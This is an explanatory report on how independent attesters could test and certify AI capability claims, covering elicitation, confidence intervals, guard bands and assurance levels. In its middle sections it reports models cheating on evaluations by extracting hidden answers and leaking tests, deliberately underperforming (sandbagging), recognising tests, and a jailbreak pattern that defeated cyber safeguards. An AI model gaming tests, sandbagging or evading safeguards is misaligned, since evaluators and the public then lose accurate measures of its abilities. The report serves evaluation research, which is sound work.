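The network's advice builds on AI 800-2, a draft guide that the US standards institute, NIST, announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists comparability, resemblance to real use, cost control and getting good performance from the model among the draft's design principles. An attester can't fully satisfy all four in a single run. It could test the model under two sets of conditions, one neutral and one best-effort, and state which claim each set of results supports.

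| Condition | Neutral setting, and what it shows | Best-effort setting, and what it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | One simple harness for all: how models compare without tailored software | The best harness found for each model: what it can do with good software |
| Tools | One fixed list, without open internet access: how models compare with equal tools | Everything a skilled user would have: what the model and tools can do together |
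| Reasoning effort | The same cap on reasoning tokens: performance for equal thinking | The level that does best in trials: peak performance |
| Token and time budget | The same money and time for all: value for money | Raised until scores stop rising: what a rich user could get |
| Attempts | One per task, averaged over several runs: how often the model succeeds | Several per task, counting any success: what a user gets who can recognise success |
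| Refusals and safeguards | Safeguards on, refusals counted as failures: what customers get | Safeguards off: what someone could get by evading or removing them |
| Human help | None: what the model can do alone | An expert guiding it: what the person and model can do together |

Access to tools can change what a test measures. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built a maze solver and a program to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no such help. Internet access needs particular care because a model can look up the answers. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft describes this choice as especially consequential.

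Copying the reasoning effort label isn't enough, because one company's "high" may involve far more reasoning than another's. More effort also doesn't always improve performance. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, and in the Adapter it did best at high effort, not maximum. An attester looking for peak performance therefore has to test the different levels.

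The number of attempts matters more for some models than for others. Suppose two models both average 70% on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 70 tasks, and the other has a 70% chance on each task. With five attempts at every task, the first model still solves 70, but the second solves nearly all of them at least once. If a user needs all five attempts to succeed, the first manages 70 tasks and the second only about 17. For this reason, the Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times, want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of each success. A model that completes an attack in 2% of attempts looks weak, but if each attempt costs $50, an attacker who can keep trying pays about $2,500 per success.

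A score measured with safeguards on is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get from the model. When UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, its experts found a single attack pattern that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI reports that they then used Codex to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically. An attester should count refusals separately even when testing a version without safeguards, because the model may still refuse some requests.

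Testing how much a model helps people requires human participants. In an uplift study, one group does a task with the model and another does it with, for example, only a search engine. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments in November on a draft guide to such studies. Benchmarks cost less but are a less direct measure. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one with 600 chemistry questions, built by Scale AI with the NIST centre formerly called CAISI. The best models answered about 67% correctly, but that score doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers.

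Best-effort testing will overstate the model's ability if the attester improves its prompts on the same questions it scores, because the prompts will be fitted to those questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With a large benchmark, the tuning group can be a smaller share. An attester with 100 tasks would have only 20 or 30 left for the score, which is too few to estimate it within a narrow range.

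The attester can't build a perfect harness for every model and task, so it needs a minimum standard of effort. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex and gives them advice on getting the best performance. For a fair comparison, the attester should ask every developer for equivalent advice and publish whatever it used.

### Scoring a model that cheats

An attester must also decide how to score tasks that a model completed by breaking the rules. In June 2026, this decision changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold. METR (2026) counts both reward hacking and any strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it slipped code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public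 model it had run in the same harness.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for the wrong skill and produces a time horizon far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving out the tasks where Sol cheated removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

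Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 25. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 71% (60 out of 85) if the attester leaves those tasks out. If the attester closes the loopholes and reruns the 15 tasks, the new score must lie between 60% and 75%, provided the other 85 results don't change. The attester should register as its main scoring rule that cheating counts as failure, publish both limits, and rerun the tasks if the gap is large. If it can't close the loopholes and the limits are as far apart as METR's, it should decline to attest a result.

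Cheating was less of a problem in older models. Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, used an AI tool to search the centre's old test logs for cheating and checked the successful cases by hand. They found successful cheating in about 0.3% of logs on each of two public benchmarks, and in 4.8% on an internal hacking benchmark. These are minimum figures, because the tool may have missed cases. In one hacking task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted this as a success. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. On one benchmark, all 14 models that CAISI examined tried to guess the answer to at least one challenge.

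Some attempts to cheat may be the tester's fault. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, and Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to state the rules clearly. It is unfair to call a guess cheating if the instructions don't forbid guessing.

### What a low score can't show

A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but if it fails, the attester may have used the wrong harness or too small a budget. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. That is usually enough for a product claim, because the developer will help the attester get a high score. On a test of dangerous capability, however, the developer benefits if the attester doesn't try very hard to get one.

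To state an upper limit, the attester needs an argument that better elicitation would not have raised the score much. The usual evidence, that extra effort has stopped helping, can be very misleading. When Astra was tested in the Standard harness, going from medium to high effort added 16 points, the next step added 4.5 and the last added 3.4. Anyone who saw only those results might have guessed that Astra's limit was around 65% or 70%, but it scored nearly 100% with a different harness.

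A convincing argument would have to cover several harnesses, including the developer's own, with the budget raised in each until the score levelled off. The attester should also train the model further on sample tasks and pay a second team to try to beat the best score. Even then, the stated limit should include a margin for methods nobody has tried.

METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. Its own measurements weren't robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable basis for judging risk, but an attester could not sign the conclusion as a measured result. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

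### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the model is trying to do well. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, could keep its score low in every harness. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research reported sandbagging by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. The model got 99% of arithmetic problems right when a good score would help it, but 34% when a document it had read said that a high score would lead the developer to remove some of its abilities.

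Apollo ran a similar test on GPT-5.5, a much newer model, and it did not underperform, scoring 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third, even though it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove abilities or block its release. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it thought its alignment was being tested. As OpenAI acknowledges, this makes the result harder to interpret, because a model may answer honestly because it suspects that its honesty is being tested.

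METR also saw Sol reason at length about its test environment. Models probably also recognise some tests without mentioning it, a possibility the International Network warns about. Current evidence suggests that leading models often recognise tests, while deliberate underperformance has mostly appeared in experiments designed to provoke it. An attester can look for deliberate underperformance by giving the model the same tasks with and without a reason to fail. The attester can also check whether a little extra training raises the score sharply, which would suggest that the model already had the ability.

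A developer could also train a model to underperform. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects unless the prompt contained a password. The models' general performance hardly changed, so to an attester without the password, they would have looked like capable models with little knowledge of weapons.

### Volkswagen and the road test

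Volkswagen did something very similar with the diesel cars it sold until 2015. Their software used steering, speed, running time and air pressure to recognise the official laboratory test. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

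Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014, without needing to see the software, by fitting portable instruments to ordinary cars and driving them. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

Regulators then changed their tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions, and it kept the details secret. The European Union had been preparing a road test before the scandal and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017. The car drives through town, countryside and motorway for 90 to 120 minutes with measuring instruments attached. At first the rules allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because portable instruments are less accurate.

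An AI attester could do the same by moving some of its testing into ordinary use. For example, it could ask several companies that use the model to mix 300 tasks with known answers into their normal work, with the same harness and budget as in the official test. If the model scores 80% in the official test but 60% on equally difficult tasks at work, it may have seen questions similar to the test's in training, or the developer may sell a weaker version. If the model does better at work, it may have been holding back in the test.

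This would work less well for dangerous capabilities. A car produces exhaust on every trip, but a model shows an ability only when somebody asks for it. Few customers ask for a working cyberattack, and safeguards should block those requests, so the absence of such attacks in ordinary use is weak evidence that the model can't carry them out. A model could also underperform in ordinary use until some rare condition is met, such as the password in van der Weij's experiment.

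Real work also rarely comes with known correct answers, and customers may not want an attester to read it. Developers can see more, at least when their own staff use the model. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Sol, found incidents of misbehaviour and shared them with METR. METR found this reassuring, but warned that a future model with fewer visible incidents might have learned to avoid detection. It said that checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which a test before release does not provide.

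## Calculating the range to be attested

After running the test, the attester must work out which true success rates are consistent with the score. Suppose a developer wants a statement that its model succeeds at less than 20% of hacking tasks of a certain kind, because a higher rate would oblige it to delay a release. The attester gives the model one attempt at each of 80 tasks, and the model solves 12, or 15%. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would solve 12 or fewer about 16% of the time, so the attester can't sign the statement yet.

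### The standard error and the Wilson interval

The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance alone, between a score and the true rate. For a score p on n independent tasks,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.15 × 0.85/80) = 0.040, or 4.0 points.

The textbook 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 7.2% to 22.8%. It is unreliable when there are few tasks or the score is near 0% or 100%, because the standard error is calculated from the score itself. If a model happens to fail almost every task, its success rate will therefore seem to be known very precisely.

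*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports how often different intervals contain the true value. With 20 cases and a true rate of 95%, the Wald interval contained it only 66% of the time. The same applies to a true rate of 5%, since the formula treats successes and failures alike. Anglin simulated text classifiers, not capability tests, but the arithmetic is the same for any count of successes.

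The Wilson interval did much better, usually coming within 2.5 points of the promised 95%. Its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In effect, it adds about four imaginary tasks to the test, two solved and two failed. For 12 out of 80 it runs from 8.8% to 24.4%. That includes 20%, so the score doesn't support the claim.

The developer could fairly object that "below 20%" concerns only the upper limit. The attester can then use a one-sided limit, which allows a 5% chance of error on that side and ignores the other. With z = 1.645, the upper limit falls to 22.7%, which is still above 20%.

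In a close case, the choice of method can determine whether the attester can sign. Using the one-sided Wilson limit, the attester could sign if the model solved as many as 10 of the 80 tasks. Using the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is wider but guarantees at least the promised coverage, the attester could sign only if the model solved 9 or fewer. The attester should therefore name the method when it registers the plan.

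### Tasks that come in families

The calculation so far has treated the 80 tasks as independent. But suppose they come in 16 families of five, and the tasks in each family involve the same kind of security flaw in different programs. A model that can exploit that kind of flaw will probably solve several tasks in the family, and one that can't may solve none, so five such tasks provide less information than five unrelated ones.

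Current practice in AI evaluation largely goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommended the clustered standard errors that social scientists use:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p)

Here s is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks in the same family. If the model tends to solve or fail related tasks together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied this to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

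An attester planning a test can use a simpler formula, the design effect. With m tasks per family and a correlation of ρ between tasks in the same family,

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1) = 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2.

Dividing 80 by 2.2 gives about 36 effective tasks. With 36 in place of 80, the Wilson interval runs from about 7% to 30%.

Even this interval is slightly too narrow, because 16 families give only a rough estimate of how much families differ. Anglin's correction multiplies the effective number of tasks by (1.96/t)², where t comes from a standard table and is 2.13 for 16 families. The result is about 31 effective tasks and an interval from 6% to 31%. In one set of simulations, between 5 and 50 people each contributed about 30 texts. Intervals that ignored this grouping contained the true value about 65% of the time, while fully corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

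Twelve successes are too few to estimate the correlation well, so the figure of 0.3 needs another source. The attester could estimate it from other models' results on the same benchmark and register it beforehand. Otherwise, a developer that has just missed the threshold will have a strong incentive to argue that the tasks were quite different from each other.

### How many tasks would be enough

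The developer might ask how large a test would have supported its claim with the same score of 15%. The one-sided Wilson limit falls below 20% when n exceeds

z² × 0.20 × 0.80/(0.20 − 0.15)² = 1.645² × 0.16/0.0025 = 173.2,

so the attester needs 174 independent tasks, or about 380 in families like these. The number rises quickly as the score approaches the threshold. A score of 18% would need about 1,080 independent tasks.

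A developer shouldn't pay for a test of 174 tasks on this basis, though. If its model's true rate is 15%, the score will be above 15% about half the time, and the test will then fail to support a true claim. For an 80% chance of supporting the claim, the developer needs about 370 independent tasks, or 810 clustered ones. Comparing two models can take even more. In an example with made-up but plausible inputs, Miller calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions.

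Adding tasks from new families provides more information than adding tasks to existing families. If the 80 tasks were in 40 families of two instead of 16 families of five, the design effect would fall to 1.3 and the tasks would be equivalent to about 62 independent ones.

### When the model solves nothing

Suppose the model had solved none of the 80 tasks. The standard error would be zero, and the Wald interval would run from 0% to 0%, which is absurd. The attester should instead find the highest true rate at which a run of 80 failures would still happen 5% of the time:

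(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) = 3.7%.

A good shortcut is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 36 effective tasks, the limit is about 8%.

If the model fails every task, the results don't show how correlated the tasks within a family are, so the attester may prefer to assume the worst. If the model would always pass or fail all the tasks in a family together, the test would amount to 16 independent tasks. The upper limit would then be 17%, and the attester could still sign "below 20%".

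Stronger claims need far more tasks. Supporting a claim of "below 1%" takes 299 independent failures. The same arithmetic applies to very high success rates. A note by a lead developer of the time-horizon method, published by METR (2026), estimates that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and that far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be allowed to be faulty. Faulty tasks are a particular danger for claims of low capability, because a task that nobody can solve pushes the score towards zero. Before attesting a score of zero, the attester needs a working solution to every task.

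### What the interval covers

| Source of variation | Does the interval cover it? | What the attester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Yes, if the tasks are a fair sample and the calculation allows for families | Add tasks, preferably in new families |
| Repeated runs | Yes | Run each task several times |
| Graders | Not if they err more in one direction | Re-mark answers by hand |
| Harness | Only if the attester tests several | Name the harness, or test more |
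| Elicitation | No | Try harder, and describe the effort |

Running each task several times reduces only part of the error. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (variation between tasks + variation within tasks/K)/n

where K is the number of runs per task. More runs shrink only the second part. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an idea of the proportions. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, two-thirds of the variance is between tasks. METR's six runs per task would then reduce the standard error by 15%, and unlimited runs by only 18%.

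Testers can also lower a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into variation between tasks, which more runs can't remove. In one of Miller's examples, the variation between tasks triples.

Whether the variation between tasks matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guide AI 800-3 in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (how well it would do on all similar questions). Suppose the attester runs each of its 80 tasks six times, the average stays at 15%, and half the variance is within tasks. For those 80 tasks alone, the standard error is √(0.064/480), or 1.2 points, and the interval runs from about 13% to 17%. The attester could then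 sign "below 20% on these 80 tasks", but still not "below 20% on tasks of this kind". The narrow statement would be true but of little use, since real attackers won't confine themselves to the 80 tasks, and a developer would be tempted to quote it as if it were the broad one.

NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. In its tests on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The method also shows where the variation comes from. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, but on one set their answers to each question were more consistent and their accuracy varied more between questions, so extra runs would help more on the other set. The method requires additional assumptions about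 the data, which an attester would have to state and check. For a signed statement, the Wilson interval with an allowance for families is probably the better default because outsiders can reproduce it more easily.

Graders add a different kind of error. If a grader wrongly passes a share f of failed answers and wrongly rejects a share r of correct ones, then

true rate = (score − f)/(1 − f − r).

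With f = 3% and r = 10%, a score of 15% becomes 13.8%. An AI grader is a text classifier of the kind Anglin studied, so Anglin's tables show how much checking it takes to measure its errors. Estimating r to within 5 points, if r is near 10%, requires about 145 correct answers. At a success rate of 15%, finding that many would mean marking about 970 answers by hand. With only 80 answers, it is simpler to have people mark all of them.

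The harness can move a score by more than any of these intervals, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 did, and adding tasks doesn't help. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks to see how reliably they rank models. They define reliability as

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model, task)/T + V(model, harness)/H + V(rest)/(T × H)]

where V is variance, T is the number of tasks and H the number of harnesses. V(model) is the part that lasts across tasks and harnesses, and the terms with two labels measure how far a model does unusually well with particular tasks or harnesses. However large T becomes, the harness term remains.

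For fixed pairs of model and harness, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. For the models by themselves it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited extra tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.1. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses each, so the estimates for individual benchmarks are rough. An attester can avoid most of this difficulty by attesting the model's result in one named harness. If the developer wants a claim about the model in any harness, the attester has to test several. A claim about an absolute rate is harder still, because a harness that helps every model equally doesn't change their ranking but can push a model's rate past 20%.

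Poor elicitation always lowers the score, so a margin on both sides of the score cannot represent it. The attester's upper limit applies only to the elicitation it tried.

### Too few hard tasks: Claude Mythos Preview

METR's time horizons may have the largest gap between the size of a test and its precision. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

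METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs for the task, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. No simple formula gives the error in that length, so METR estimates it by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of tasks at random from its own suite, with some tasks appearing more than once and others not at all, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting lengths form the interval.

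The suite has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to over 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours, according to METR (2026). If a model solves nearly every task up to several hours long, only a handful remain to show where it starts to fail, so the result changes a lot depending on which of those the random draw includes. Adding a hundred ten-minute tasks would hardly narrow the interval. The upper limit of 55 hours is also longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

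METR's intervals used to extend by about a factor of two in each direction. For Mythos Preview, the lower limit is about half the estimate, but the upper limit is more than three times the estimate. The interval also doesn't account for some judgement calls. For example, using a different convention for human completion times could change a time horizon by more than a quarter.

An attester could sign a statement that the model's time horizon on such tasks is at least 8.5 hours. It couldn't sign the headline figure, "at least 16 hours", at 95% confidence. It also couldn't sign any useful upper limit, which a claim of low capability would need. METR labels measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

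On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they cover tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Such tasks are expensive to calibrate because it means paying skilled people to spend days on each one. Even in the older suite, most of the longer tasks had estimated times instead of measured ones.

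### Deciding near the threshold

Laboratories that test physical products have the same difficulty when a measurement falls close to a legal limit. If a laboratory declares whether a product meets a limit, ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires it to document its decision rule. A common rule uses a guard band, a safety margin between the legal limit and the stricter limit that the laboratory applies. If a steel rod may be at most 10.00 mm thick and the guard band is 0.02 mm, the laboratory passes only rods that measure 9.98 mm or less.

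For the claim "below 20%" on 80 independent tasks, the guard band for 95% confidence is

1.645 × √(0.20 × 0.80/80) = 7.4 points.

The attester would sign only if the score were 12.6% or lower, which means at most 10 tasks. With 36 effective tasks, the guard band is 10.9 points and the maximum is 7 tasks. Comparing the one-sided Wilson limit with 20% gives the same result, but a guard band lets the attester register the rule as a simple count before the test.

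Guard bands shift the risk of error from one party to another. The table gives the chance that the attester signs "below 20%" after a test of 80 independent tasks, under each of three rules.

| Rule | True rate 15% | True rate 20% | True rate 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard band below the threshold: at most 10 solved | 33% | 6% | 0.5% |
| No guard band: at most 15 solved | 86% | 46% | 12% |
| Guard band above the threshold: at most 21 solved | over 99% | 93% | 66% |

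Under the first rule, the developer bears most of the risk. If the true rate is 15%, its claim is true, but it gets the statement only a third of the time. Under the last rule, the public bears the risk, because the attester would sign for a model with a true rate of 25% about two times in three. ILAC, an international body for laboratory accreditation, warns in *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) that without a guard band, the risk of wrongly accepting an item can be as high as 50%.

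The party that wants the statement should normally bear the risk, because it can reduce that risk by paying for more tasks. This applies to commercial claims too, so a developer that advertises a success rate above 70% should have to score well above that figure.

Twelve out of 80 doesn't establish that the rate is below 20% or that it is above 20%, so an attester who refuses to sign "below 20%" should report the result as undecided. The developer's safety policy determines what happens next. If the policy requires precautions only once a test has shown a rate above 20%, an undecided result lets the release go ahead, and the developer gains from a small test. If the policy requires precautions until a test has shown a rate below 20%, the developer has a reason to pay for a large test.

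### Publishing a band

An attester could publish a band, such as "10% to 20%", instead of an exact score. Bands discourage readers from treating a one-point lead as meaningful. A developer also learns less about the private questions each time it submits a model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that competitors find it much harder to tune their entries to the hidden answers when a leaderboard announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.

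Attesting to a band still requires a large test. The running example's interval of 7% to 30% overlaps three 10-point bands. For a score of 15%, the attester needs about 250 independent tasks, or 540 clustered ones, to fit a two-sided 95% interval within the band from 10% to 20%. With fewer tasks, it should list every band that the interval overlaps.

Bands also conceal some changes and exaggerate others. A model that improves from 11% to 19% stays in the same band, though it solves almost twice as many tasks, while one that improves from 19% to 21% moves up a band. If the capability is dangerous, a regulator may need to be warned of a change within a band.

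The edges also give developers a reason to manipulate results. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car Notches*, found that carmakers adjusted vehicles' fuel-economy ratings to fall just on the favourable side of the cut-offs for an American tax and for fuel-economy labels. An AI developer could do the same by making small changes to a model until it fell into the better band. A model could also reach that band by chance. If the true rate is 22% and the attester uses no guard band, the model has a 29% chance of scoring below 20% on 80 independent tasks. Over three attempts with fresh tasks, the chance of at least one such score is 64%. A guard band reduces these chances to about 2% and 7%.

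An attester could limit the damage by publishing the interval next to the band and giving the exact count to a regulator. When the questions are safe from tuning and the score isn't sensitive, it is better to publish the count and the interval without a band, because readers can then apply their own thresholds.

### Repeated looks and many claims

After a score of 12 out of 80, the developer will probably ask the attester to run more tasks. That is reasonable if the registered plan allowed for it, but each extra look at the results adds another chance of error. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated the effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. If a tester calculates an ordinary 95% interval at five equally spaced points during data collection, the chance that at least one of the intervals misses the true value is about 14%. With ten looks, it is 19%.

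Drug trials deal with this by fixing the number of looks in advance and demanding stronger evidence at each one. If the attester plans two equally spaced looks at the claim "below 20%", it should replace the multiplier of 1.645 with about 1.88. A final score of 15% would then need about 225 independent tasks instead of 174. The attester has to count each test of a new version of the model as a separate attempt, not as a second look at the same data, for the same reason that Meta's best score out of 27 variants was too high.

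Testing many claims about one model causes a similar problem. If a developer requests 20 claims that are all false but borderline, each with a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of claims. Each false claim may then have at most a 0.25% chance of passing, and supporting "below 20%" with a score of 15% takes about 505 independent tasks.

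Correcting the range for the number of claims tested is demanding and isn't always necessary. A hospital that reads only the medical result needs only that result to be reliable, whatever else the attester tested. The correction matters when the developer can choose which results to advertise. The attester can address much of this problem by publishing every claim it tested, including those it refused to sign.

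The correction is also unnecessary for a single statement that a model is below the threshold on all of ten dangerous skills. The attester signs only if every test passes at the ordinary 5% level. If the model is above the threshold on even one skill, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that skill's test, so the attester has at most a 5% chance of signing. This rule makes it harder for the developer of a safe model to get the statement signed, because the model has ten chances to fail by bad luck. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time.

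## Writing the statement and deciding when it expires

A range such as "10% to 20%" is of little use until readers know how thoroughly it was checked and how long they can rely on it. Accountants have the same problem when they sign statements about things other than a company's accounts, such as its greenhouse gas emissions, and their standards supply much of the wording an attester needs.

### What accountants are prepared to sign

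*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively, for example that a company's emissions figure is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant may examine fewer items and rely more on questioning staff. The accountant then concludes only that nothing suggested the figure was materially wrong, and must warn readers in the report that this level of assurance is substantially lower.

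A third kind of report gives factual findings without an opinion. Under IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the accountant carries out procedures agreed with the client and reports the results. For example, a developer could hire someone to run one benchmark with chosen settings and report that the model solved 12 of 80 tasks. The accountant must state in the report that they don't vouch for the choice of procedures, and the accountants' international ethics code doesn't require independence for this work. Such a report is therefore weak evidence when the developer chose the test.

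Reasonable assurance fits best when a capability range comes from the attester's own test, because the attester saw the whole test. The assurance level is separate from the confidence level. A 95% interval accounts for chance, while assurance concerns the risk that the attester tested the wrong model or relied on false records.

Limited assurance fits claims that the attester can only partly check, such as the developer's count of its earlier runs. It is also the most an attester can offer for a claim that no method would push a dangerous capability above some limit, since the attester can only report that none of the methods it tried did so. One report can combine limited and reasonable assurance, as a sample in IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) does.

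The accountant can accept the claim without reservations (an unqualified conclusion), accept it "except for" a stated problem (a qualified conclusion), or reject it because the errors are both material and pervasive (an adverse conclusion). If the accountant couldn't get enough evidence, they issue a disclaimer, which states that they have reached no conclusion.

In the earlier example of three developers reporting scores on the same 1,000 tasks, A's 72% would get an unqualified conclusion. B's 81% would get a qualified one, because B used five times the common token budget. C's 84% would get an adverse one, because undeclared retries inflated it throughout. An attester would have to withhold a conclusion on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, because METR's estimates depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Each conclusion is about whether the reported result is accurate, not whether the score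 is good, so a model that solves 5% of the tasks gets an unqualified conclusion if its developer claimed 5%.

The word "attestation" could confuse people who know accounting, because in ISAE 3000 an "attestation engagement" is one where someone other than the accountant made the measurement. An accountant who makes the measurement performs a "direct engagement" and has to adapt the standard's requirements to it.

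### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI developers. The dates and costs below are their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors check | What they take on trust | Feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Their own tests through the model's interface, over weeks or a few months; some documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
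| AAL-2, moderate | Also a sample of the company's own tests, logs and decisions, and whether the tested model is the deployed one | That the parts they didn't sample are similar, and that nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models from the inside, all major training runs and computing records, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
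| AAL-4, very high | Also hardware, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections, by several separate teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

METR's access at Anthropic covers much of what AAL-2 requires, so that level is probably feasible now at a willing company. AAL-3 isn't, at least under that arrangement, because METR can't see the models' architecture.

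Brundage and colleagues designed the levels to judge the safety and security of a whole company, for uses as demanding as checking an agreement between the United States and China, which they think might require AAL-4. To grade a single capability result, an attester could drop the governance interviews and keep the logs and computing records that bear on the result. It should also confirm at every level that the tested model is the one on sale, because a buyer can't use a range without knowing which model it describes. Brundage and colleagues introduce that check at AAL-2.

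Elicitation needs its own grade because the levels rise mainly with how much access the auditors have and how little they take on trust. An auditor could read every record and still test the model with a poor harness.

The conclusions also need numbers. The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that three weeks of testing found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A capability statement would include the number of attacks tried, the number that worked and the range of success rates consistent with those results.

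With these changes, an attester that runs its own test needs roughly the access of AAL-1 plus the check on the model's identity. An attester that vouches for the developer's score needs the logs and repeat runs of AAL-2, the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch cherry-picked results. Neither attester should print "AAL-1" or "AAL-2" on its statement, because readers would think somebody had audited the company.

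### Reporting guidance from 2025 and 2026

Guidance for AI evaluators covers test conditions in more detail than the accountants' standards do, but offers less on conclusions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to record the model version, the settings they used and those they tried and discarded, the exact version of the test code, and full logs, including those of any AI grader. Its guide warns that companies serving the same model may compress it or shorten the text it can handle, so evaluators should also record the provider. The guide leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, but notes that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test. NIST's draft guide, AI 800-2, does have a part on analysing and reporting results.

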